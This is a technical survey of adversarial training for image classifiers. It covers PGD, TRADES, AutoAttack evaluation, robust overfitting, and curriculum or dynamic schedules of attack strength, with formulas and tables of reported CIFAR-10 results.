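# Reweighting examples and scheduling attack strength in adversarial training

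## Background: adversarial training and its two adjustable parts

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers and other machine-learning models harder to fool. At each training step, an attack algorithm alters the training images to make the current model misclassify them, and the model then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. In the standard form, the attack strength stays fixed and every image counts equally. Since 2018, researchers have proposed many methods that change one or the other. Some strengthen the attack as training proceeds or adapt it to each image, while others give more weight to images that the model only just classifies correctly. Whether these methods beat the standard form depends a good deal on how researchers measure robustness.

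### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered within a small allowed range so that a model misclassifies it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image too. In the best-known case, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after each pixel value was changed by at most 0.007. On that network's input scale, 0.007 is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

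The panda comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who also offered an explanation. Suppose a model computes a score as a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Shifting every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but $n$ is large, so the score can move a long way. Neural networks are close enough to linear, they argued, for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

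$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, for which the usual radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps.

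Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images. On handwritten digits, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This drop overstates the gain in robustness, because a model can learn to resist the one-step attack but few others.

### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. They wrote training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

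$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

The inner part looks for the change $\delta$ that hurts the model most while altering no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those worst cases. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small version of the FGSM step:

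$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon \big( x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y)) \big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. PGD-K is the attack with $K$ steps. It starts from a random point within the radius, so the same image gets a somewhat different attack each time it is used in training. For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" uses seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, in units of 1/255. The steps can therefore move a pixel by up to 14 in total, almost the full width of the allowed range, which is 16.

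Two results support this approximation. First, PGD run from $10^5$ random starts around a single image ended at many different points, but the losses there were close together with no extreme outliers, which suggests that more searching with gradients would gain little. Second, Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies treating the altered image as fixed in the outer step, even though the attack would change with the parameters, provided that the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, and Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss still fell steadily. A method that deliberately weakens the attack moves further from the theorem's conditions.

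Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% natural accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images). Its robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. They also found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse into predicting the same class for every image, although the same networks learned well from clean images. A full-strength attack from the first epoch (one pass through the training data) can evidently prevent some models from learning.

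### Weights and strengths in one objective

Most of the later methods fit into a single formula. Give example $i$ at epoch $t$ an instance weight $w_i(t)$ and an attack strength $s_i(t)$:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t) \, \ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i), y_i), \qquad \tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{Attack}_\theta\big(x_i, y_i; \, s_i(t)\big)$$

The strength $s_i(t)$ stands for the attack's settings, mainly the number of steps $K$ and the radius $\epsilon$, and sometimes a rule for stopping early. Standard adversarial training (AT) sets $w_i(t) = 1$ and $s_i(t) = (K, \epsilon)$ for every example in every epoch.

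Reweighting methods vary $w$ and usually keep $s$ fixed. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), for example, gives larger weights to examples closer to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The weights normally average 1, because raising their average would also raise the effective learning rate. Curricula vary $s$ over time, typically from weak to strong, and other methods vary it by example. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces the methods that vary $s$ to doubt about whether the worst-case examples found by the inner maximum are always the right ones to train on.

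The weight $w_i$ and the attack strength $s_i$ have overlapping effects, although the notation separates them. Even when the weights are equal, cross-entropy gives hard examples more influence. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 under attack, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score has magnitude 0.01. At a probability of 0.1, the magnitude is 0.9, ninety times as large. Explicit weights multiply this built-in weighting. A weaker attack usually leaves the correct class with a higher probability, so lowering $s_i$ usually reduces the example's influence, as lowering $w_i$ does.

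Both ideas came from other areas of machine learning. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed curriculum learning in 2009, reasoning that a model may learn better if it sees easy examples before hard ones. Boosting, from the 1990s, trains a series of classifiers and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Focal loss, introduced for object detection in 2017, shrinks the loss on examples that the model already classifies confidently.

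### TRADES

Many of these methods start from a variant of adversarial training rather than from AT itself. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into two parts: the images it gets wrong without any attack, and the images it gets right but which lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

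$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \Big[ \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')) \Big]$$

The second term penalises any change in the prediction between the clean image and the attacked one, whatever the label. The factor $1/\lambda$ sets the weight of this term relative to the first. On a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered natural accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and $1/\lambda = 6$, Zhang and colleagues reported 84.92% natural accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Anyone building a reweighting method on TRADES has to choose which of the two terms the weights multiply.

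### Measuring robustness

Every figure for robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed on images where the tested attack failed. PGD-20 on the cross-entropy loss is the usual first test because it takes little compute.

The choice of loss matters more than one might expect. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and compared seven objective functions for the search. Cross-entropy did worst, and the best and worst differed by a factor of three in quality. The ones that did well included the gap between logits, the raw class scores $z$ that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. With such an objective they defeated defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0.5%, on every image they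 tried. In work on adversarial training, "the CW attack" usually means PGD with their margin in place of cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

This is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the true one. Attacks called CW can differ greatly in strength, however. Mądry and colleagues measured 46.8% accuracy under CW, within about a point of their PGD-20 result. Zhang and colleagues reported 81.24% under an attack they call C&W for a network that scored 56.61% under PGD-20, so their version was clearly much weaker.

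In gradient masking, a model's gradients mislead even a good attack, so the model looks more robust than it is. This is a worse problem than a weak attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on gradient masking, and broke six of those completely and one partly. They listed five warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the model beat attacks with it, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, a larger radius does not help the attacker, and an unlimited radius still leaves some images correctly classified. They judged that adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it did not mask gradients. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation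 Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that a defence can pass the checks for all five signs and still owe its apparent robustness to masking.

Masking can also arise without any odd component in the network. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \ell = -(1 - p_y) \nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, every term is close to zero, and computer arithmetic rounds the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying all logits by a large constant produces this state and changes no decision. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated it on a published CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). Almost all of its gradient entries were zero and PGD was useless, until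 they divided the logits by a constant and the attack began to work.

Their remedy was AutoAttack (AA), a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. The first is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size, which starts at twice the radius and halves whenever progress stalls. The second uses the same procedure on a loss that divides the CW margin by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, so that the scale of the logits cancels. AutoAttack runs a version of it that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

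Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 models whose outputs involve no randomness. In all but one the robust accuracy came out below the published figure, and in 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Four of their CIFAR-10 results, at a radius of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031, show how differently models can fare (all figures in %):

| Model | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy as published | Automatic PGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
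|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.04 |
| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | 84.92 | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.08 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 40.22 |
| Zhang and Xu (2020) | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 36.45 |

AT and TRADES each lose about three points. The model of Zhang and Xu loses 32 and ends up below the baseline it had appeared to beat by more than 20, even though a well-tuned PGD attack on cross-entropy does not reveal the weakness. A gain under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because it may come from either a better decision boundary or less useful gradients. Gains from reweighting deserve particular suspicion, since the weights change how confident the model becomes and on which examples. AutoAttack has since become the common benchmark. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed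 Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used it to rank more than 120 defences. Croce and Hein themselves called AutoAttack a minimal test, and like PGD it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Robust overfitting

Even under a stronger attack, a comparison is unfair if the two models come from different points in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for longer, which rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, hurts badly in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the model with PGD-10 as it trained. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting.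 Robust accuracy also fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on the much larger ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. When they reran TRADES, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

Rice and colleagues evaluated plain AT at its best checkpoint, the copy of the model saved at the epoch with the highest robust accuracy. It reached 57.7% under the same PGD-20 test that Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly above the 56.6% published for TRADES. This result suggests that much of the apparent algorithmic progress came from comparing a method that was stopped early with a baseline that was trained for too long.

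Researchers tried the usual remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large parameters and two ways of distorting or blending the training images. None did better than stopping training early, and only adding unlabelled images to early stopping clearly improved on it. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, later proved that, given enough capacity and well-separated classes, there are networks that fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still generalise well. This does not mean that training will find them. Researchers still disagree about what causes the overfitting, and some blame the hardest training examples.

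For these reasons, careful papers report results for both the best checkpoint and the last. A method that raises the last checkpoint's result by several points but leaves the best checkpoint's result unchanged offers no more than early stopping, which requires no extra training. Picking the best checkpoint by its test-set score is a mild form of cheating, but it is avoidable. Rice and colleagues got 53.1% robust accuracy on a ResNet-18 when they chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images, against 53.3% when they chose it on the test set.

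The gain from early stopping holds under stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 53.42% robust accuracy for the early-stopped AT model that Rice and colleagues released, about the same as TRADES and nine points above the original model of Mądry and colleagues. The networks differ in size, so the nine points cannot all be attributed to early stopping. Still, a weighting or scheduling method that beats the original 44% but not the early-stopped model has not yet beaten standard adversarial training.

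## 2018 to 2019: raising the number of attack steps during training

The number of PGD steps is the easiest part of the attack to schedule. Since full-strength PGD from the first epoch can stop small networks from learning, it seems natural to start with clean or weakly attacked images and add steps as the model improves. This also saves compute, since every step requires a forward and a backward pass. Two methods of this kind date from 2018 and 2019, before AutoAttack and before Rice and colleagues showed how much AT gains from early stopping. The papers therefore report gains over a weaker baseline, and under weaker attacks, than a researcher would use today.

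### Curriculum Adversarial Training

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) argued that AT overfits because it uses a strong attack from the beginning. In the paper's CIFAR-10 run of AT, accuracy on attacked test images peaked at about 45% and then fell. Rice and colleagues named this pattern robust overfitting two years later.

Their attack, written PGD(k), takes k steps of size ε/k from the unaltered image. PGD(0) leaves the image unchanged, and PGD(1) is the same as FGSM. The step sizes add up to exactly ε, so raising k refines the direction of the attack but does not enlarge the change. A pixel reaches the edge of the allowed range only if all k steps push it the same way. The PGD-7 attack of Mądry and colleagues has larger steps and a random start, so it can recover from an early step in the wrong direction.

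Training proceeds in lessons:

1. Lesson 0 uses clean images, and lesson $l$ uses PGD($l$). The last lesson is 7 for CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, and 10 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, at 12/255.
2. After each epoch, the algorithm attacks a held-out validation set with every attack from PGD(0) to PGD($l$). It counts the images that the model classifies correctly under all of them.
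3. Once that count has gone ten epochs without rising, the algorithm restores the parameters from the best epoch and starts the next lesson.

Cai and colleagues reported that this basic schedule shortened training considerably but did not make the model more robust. They attributed the lack of improvement to two problems and added a remedy for each.

One problem was forgetting. On SVHN, a ResNet-50 classified almost 100% of images correctly under PGD(6) and PGD(7) at the end of lesson 7. During lesson 9, its accuracy under PGD(6) fell below 10%. The remedy, batch mixing, splits each batch equally among all the strengths used so far, so that the loss in lesson $l$ becomes

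$$\frac{1}{l+1} \sum_{i=0}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[ \ell\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{PGD}(i)(x)), y\big) \big]$$

In lesson 7, then, an eighth of the batch is clean and only an eighth gets the seven-step attack.

The forgetting is a warning sign. PGD(6) and PGD(9) search the same range around each image, so a model that resisted the worst point in that range would resist both. A model that loses nearly all its accuracy under the weaker attack while training on the stronger one has probably learned to resist the points that one attack tends to find, but little of the rest of the range.

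The other problem was that the trained models failed against attacks with more steps than those used in training. To address this, Cai and colleagues used quantisation. Before classifying an image, the model rounds each pixel value to a 4-bit integer, which leaves 16 levels. The rounding happens only when the model is in use, so researchers can add it to any trained network. Cai and colleagues reasoned that rounding leaves a small, finite set of possible adversarial examples, so a strong attack will often produce the same rounded image as a weak one.

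The set is still large. At a radius of 8/255, the allowed range for a pixel is about as wide as one 4-bit level, so the attacker can usually choose between two neighbouring levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which gives roughly $2^{3072}$ combinations. Experiments are needed to show whether strong and weak attacks coincide in a space of that size.

### What the curriculum contributed

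Cai and colleagues measured worst-case accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly under every attack on a list. On CIFAR-10, the full method raised the worst-case accuracy of a DenseNet-161, a large image network, from 46.18% with AT to 69.27%. On SVHN, worst-case accuracy rose from 40.38% to 75.66%, comparing the best network for each method. Natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.36%, about five points below that of an ordinary network. If these numbers held up, the method would be far ahead of the early-stopped AT model from Rice and colleagues, which scored 53.42% under AutoAttack.

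They also tested the parts separately. The table gives worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 (in %), with and without the 4-bit rounding:

| Training | ResNet-50, no rounding | ResNet-50, rounding | DenseNet-161, no rounding | DenseNet-161, rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 45.39 | 46.27 | 46.18 | 47.04 |
| Curriculum alone | 41.09 | 62.78 | 41.40 | 61.25 |
| Batch mixing alone | 38.69 | 39.90 | 33.82 | 35.33 |
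| Curriculum with batch mixing | 2.85 | 65.93 | 1.20 | 69.27 |

Without rounding, the curriculum lowers accuracy. On the ResNet-50, accuracy is four points lower than with AT, and adding the curriculum to batch mixing reduces it from 38.69% to 2.85%. The curriculum also lowers accuracy for both networks on SVHN, where it scores 0.00% and 0.01% on its own. With rounding, the curriculum helps in every pairing of network and data set. Cai and colleagues concluded that it is useful when combined with batch mixing and rounding. The ResNet-50 result supports this, since removing only the curriculum from the combination lowers accuracy by 26 points, from 65.93% to 39.90%. For a ResNet-50 on SVHN, however, the drop is only three points, from 75.66% to 72.67%.

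The model trained using the curriculum with batch mixing had 73.36% accuracy under the attacks it had trained on, PGD(0) to PGD(7), compared with 45.78% for AT. Its accuracy fell to 2.85% when the evaluation added attacks with more steps and the other attacks on the list. So it looked much more robust than AT under weak attacks but had almost no robustness under strong ones. Rounding then appeared to restore 63 points to this model, while adding less than one point to AT.

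Rounding may remove the perturbations that defeat the curriculum-trained network, or it may only disrupt adversarial examples that the attacker computed without accounting for it. In the second case, an attacker who accounted for rounding would find others. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how the attacks handled the rounding step.

Rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere, so an attack that differentiates through it has no direction to follow. An attack that ignores the rounding and computes gradients on the bare network is tuned to inputs that the network will never receive. Attackers usually get around this by applying the rounding when computing the loss but treating it as the identity when computing the gradient. Cai and colleagues list thirteen versions of PGD with up to 100 steps, an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, and black-box attacks, which build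 adversarial examples on a substitute model. They do not say that any of the gradient attacks adjusted for the rounding in this or any other way, although they cite earlier work that had easily broken quantisation used as the only defence. The black-box attacks do not need gradients through the rounding, but such attacks tend to be weak against adversarially trained models.

Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) later reported in *SAT* that the method suffers from gradient masking. They left it out of their AutoAttack comparison, partly because its non-differentiable step makes it hard to compare with other defences. There appears to be no published AutoAttack result for the full method. Until there is one, the 69.27% is poor evidence for raising the number of steps. The 41.09% from the curriculum alone is better evidence of whether this helps, and it is below AT's result.

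### A better measure of attack strength

In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019), Wang, Ma and colleagues kept the idea of a curriculum but rejected step count as the measure of difficulty. Extra steps can overshoot a good adversarial example, and the same number of steps may produce a strong attack on one image and a weak one on another. When they trained a network with the step-count curriculum, its adversarial examples at a given stage varied widely in quality.

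They proposed measuring how much the attack could still improve. Let $x$ be the original image, $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ steps, and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x^{(k)}$. Their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

$$c(x^{(k)}) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle z - x^{(k)}, \, g \rangle = \epsilon \|g\|_1 - \langle x^{(k)} - x, \, g \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for multiplying two images pixel by pixel and summing the products, and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The middle expression is the most that any allowed image $z$ could further raise the loss if the loss were linear. The right-hand side follows because the best $z$ moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.

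Each pixel therefore contributes the size of its gradient times its distance from the edge of the allowed range that the gradient points to. Suppose the radius is 8 and an image has two pixels, with gradients 0.3 and −0.1, which the attack has so far shifted by +8 and +2. The first pixel is already at its edge, +8, and contributes 0. The second is 10 away from its edge, −8, and contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the FOSC is 1. The FOSC falls to 0 when every pixel is at the edge its gradient points to, or when the gradient vanishes.

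Several experiments on CIFAR-10 support the measure. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network with ten-step PGD, attacked the test images and sorted them into 20 groups by FOSC. Accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC decreased. For individual images, FOSC fell steadily towards 0 with more steps, but the loss settled at very different values for different images, so no single loss threshold could separate finished attacks from unfinished ones.

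FOSC also tracked the robustness of trained models better than loss did. Among models trained with different step sizes, the most robust had adversarial examples with FOSC values concentrated near 0, although the loss distributions barely differed between models. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 at a step size of ε/6 made little difference to robustness or to FOSC. Twelve steps of that size can cross the whole allowed range, so further steps add little. This is a fairly direct argument against measuring attack strength by step count.

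However, FOSC can be misleading when gradient masking makes a model's gradients vanish. The formula then gives a value near zero even if the attack has not increased the loss.

### Dynamic adversarial training

Wang and colleagues then asked when in training good convergence matters. They replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final model was more robust. The change also raised the share of late-training adversarial examples with a FOSC below 0.1 from under 30% to over 35%. Strong attacks seemed unnecessary early in training, and possibly harmful.

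Their method, dynamic adversarial training, turns this into a schedule. At epoch $t$, the attack on an image stops once its FOSC falls to a threshold

$$c_t = \max\Big(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'} c_{\max}, \; 0\Big)$$

For CIFAR-10, $c_{\max}$ is 0.5 and $T'$ is 100, out of 120 epochs. The value of $c_{\max}$ can be estimated from the average FOSC of a batch of FGSM examples. The algorithm checks every image after each PGD step and keeps attacking only those whose FOSC is above the threshold, for up to ten steps. The threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and 0 from epoch 100, so for the last 20 epochs practically every image gets all ten steps and the method becomes standard AT. The published pseudocode reverses the inequality, so it would continue the attack only on images that have already met the threshold. The comment beside that line gives the correct rule.

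The number of attack steps varies between images, even though they all share the same threshold. An image with small gradients may meet the threshold used early in training before the attack has moved it much. The schedule therefore adapts the attack to each image to some extent. Friendly adversarial training later did this by stopping PGD soon after the model misclassifies the image.

Wang and colleagues also proved a convergence result. Write $L_S(\theta)$ for the average worst-case training loss, and suppose that every attack reaches a FOSC of at most δ. With a suitable learning rate, after $T$ updates,

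$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E} \, \|\nabla L_S(\theta^t)\|_2^2 \; \le \; 4\sigma \sqrt{\frac{L \Delta}{T}} + \frac{2 L_{\theta x}^2 \, \delta}{\mu}$$

Here σ² bounds the noise from training on small batches, Δ is the distance from the initial loss to the lowest possible loss, and $L$ measures how quickly the gradient of $L_S$ can change. $L_{\theta x}$ measures how much the parameter gradient changes when the image does. The first term shrinks as training goes on, leaving the second, which depends on the quality of the attack. If the loss around each image is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards with curvature at least μ, then an attack with a FOSC of δ lies within $\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$ of the true worst case. The parameter gradient is then off by at most $L_{\theta x}\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$, and putting this error into the standard analysis of stochastic gradient descent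 gives the bound.

The theorem gives the method only limited support. Its floor is lowest when the attack is good throughout training. If δ varies, the same proof works with its average, and weak early attacks raise that average. The theorem therefore limits the harm from a weak start but gives no reason to expect a benefit. Its assumption of strong concavity is also doubtful. Strong concavity would allow only one maximum around each image, but Mądry and colleagues found that PGD from different random starts ended at many different points. The theorem also concerns training loss, which is a poor guide to test accuracy when robust overfitting is the main problem.

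In practice, Wang and colleagues measured gains of a few points (CIFAR-10, radius 8/255, all figures in %):

| Network | Training | Natural accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers | Standard AT | 66.31 | 48.65 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Eight layers | Step-count curriculum | 72.40 | 50.47 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| Eight layers | Dynamic | 72.17 | 52.81 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| Wide ResNet | Standard AT | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
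| Wide ResNet | Step-count curriculum | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Wide ResNet | Dynamic | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

Dynamic training's lead over AT shrinks as the attack gets stronger. On the Wide ResNet, the lead is seven points under FGSM, three under PGD-20 and half a point under CW. The step-count curriculum of Cai and colleagues does no better than AT under PGD-20 and is 4.5 points worse under CW. This agrees with their own result for the curriculum when it is used without rounding.

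Under black-box attacks the gap looks larger, with accuracy of about 72% for dynamic training and 66% for AT on the eight-layer network. These figures are almost the same as the models' natural accuracies, so the attacks had very little effect and the gap mostly reflects accuracy on clean images.

The AT figures for the Wide ResNet are those that Mądry and colleagues had published. Rice and colleagues later reached 57.7% under PGD-20 with early-stopped AT, nine points above dynamic training, although training settings differed too. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, slight differences in such settings, for example in how strongly training penalises large parameters, changed robust accuracy by as much as 5%, which is more than the PGD-20 gain from the FOSC schedule.

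### Dynamic training under AutoAttack

Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner ran a fairer test by retraining models with both adversarial training (AT) and dynamic training. They kept each model's epoch with the highest robust accuracy on validation data and evaluated it with AutoAttack (AA). MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

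| Data set and radius | Network | AT, natural | AT, AA | Dynamic, natural | Dynamic, AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-20 | 80.67 | 45.19 | 81.83 | 42.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide ResNet | 86.18 | 49.72 | 86.72 | 45.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | ResNet-20 | 63.66 | 23.78 | 57.28 | 18.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | ResNet-20 | 41.68 | 15.21 | 31.21 | 14.36 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ResNet-20 | 51.76 | 21.93 | 54.65 | 20.85 |
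| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wide ResNet | 60.77 | 24.54 | 54.71 | 20.35 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small CNN | 98.07 | 85.47 | 98.93 | 92.24 |
| MNIST, 0.45 | Small CNN | 11.22 | 11.22 | 97.98 | 65.71 |
| Imagenette, 16/255 | ResNet-34 | 49.10 | 28.00 | 66.20 | 30.30 |
| Imagenette, 24/255 | ResNet-34 | 42.55 | 21.05 | 52.50 | 24.50 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, dynamic training is less robust than AT in all six comparisons, by one to five points. Sitawarin and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise. Even so, their results don't show the advantage that Wang and colleagues reported.

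Part of the reason may be that the schedule conflicts with early stopping. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, AT was most robust shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Sitawarin and colleagues made that cut at epoch 40 of 100, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the FOSC threshold did not reach zero until epoch 80. Robust overfitting may therefore have begun before the attack reached full strength.

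Dynamic training did beat AT on MNIST and Imagenette. At a radius of 0.45 on MNIST, AT collapsed into giving every image the same output, while dynamic training reached 65.71% under AutoAttack. Sitawarin and colleagues tried other optimisers, learning rates and random seeds, but could not get AT to train at any radius of 0.35 or more. On Imagenette, dynamic training beat AT by two to three points and had much higher natural accuracy. The best case for a curriculum is thus a task on which AT struggles to learn at all, though a curriculum does not always help there. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, AT also did badly and dynamic training did worse.

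P-SAT, proposed by Sitawarin and colleagues, is also a curriculum. It stops PGD when the predicted probability of the best wrong class exceeds that of the true class by more than a threshold, and it raises the threshold from 0 to 1 during training. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, P-SAT scored 44.54% on the ResNet-20, 0.7 points below AT, and 50.75% on the Wide ResNet, one point above AT. Its natural accuracy was higher than AT's on both networks, by 3.3 and 0.7 points respectively. These results are more modest and more believable than those of 2018 and 2019.

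Bai and colleagues credit curricula mainly with improving accuracy on clean images and shortening training. Accuracy on clean images does not always improve, however. On CIFAR-100, dynamic training raised it by about three points with the ResNet-20 but lowered it by six with the Wide ResNet.

The saving in compute is easier to defend. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made it their main goal in *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*. Their method, DEAT, starts with one pass over each batch of clean images and adds passes later in training. Every pass updates both the images and the model's parameters. A version that added a pass every three epochs needed about a quarter of the gradient computations of PGD-7 training and half those of an existing fast method, whose robustness it roughly matched. Another version adds a pass when the total size of the image gradients exceeds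 a threshold. The attack already computes this total, which is the $\|g\|_1$ term of the FOSC summed over the training set.

An automatic trigger of this kind addresses a practical complaint about both earlier curricula. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), which introduced friendly adversarial training, argues that they need hand-tuning to decide when the attack should get harder. This is a little unfair to Cai and colleagues, whose validation rule makes that decision. The complaint fits dynamic training better, because Sitawarin and colleagues had to shorten its FOSC schedule from 80 epochs to between 30 and 50 for MNIST, Imagenette and the larger radii on CIFAR-10 to make it competitive.

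### Forgetting and recycled adversarial examples

A model can also forget without a curriculum. AT creates new adversarial examples in every epoch and discards the old ones, so the model may become vulnerable again to examples it had already learned to classify. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) illustrated this with a small network that separated two classes of points in a plane. After training on the adversarial examples from epoch 116, the network misclassified some of those from epoch 115.

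Their method stores the adversarial examples from one epoch and uses them again in the next. Added to TRADES, the loss for an image $x$ in epoch $n$ is

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x'_n)\big) + \beta' \big(1 - p_y(x'_{n-1})\big) \, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x'_{n-1})\big)$$

Here $x'_n$ and $x'_{n-1}$ are the adversarial examples from the current and previous epochs, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The first two terms are the standard TRADES loss. The third trains the model to keep its prediction stable on the old example too, and the instance weight $1 - p_y$ makes this term larger when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Mahdi and colleagues set β to 5 and β′ to 2.

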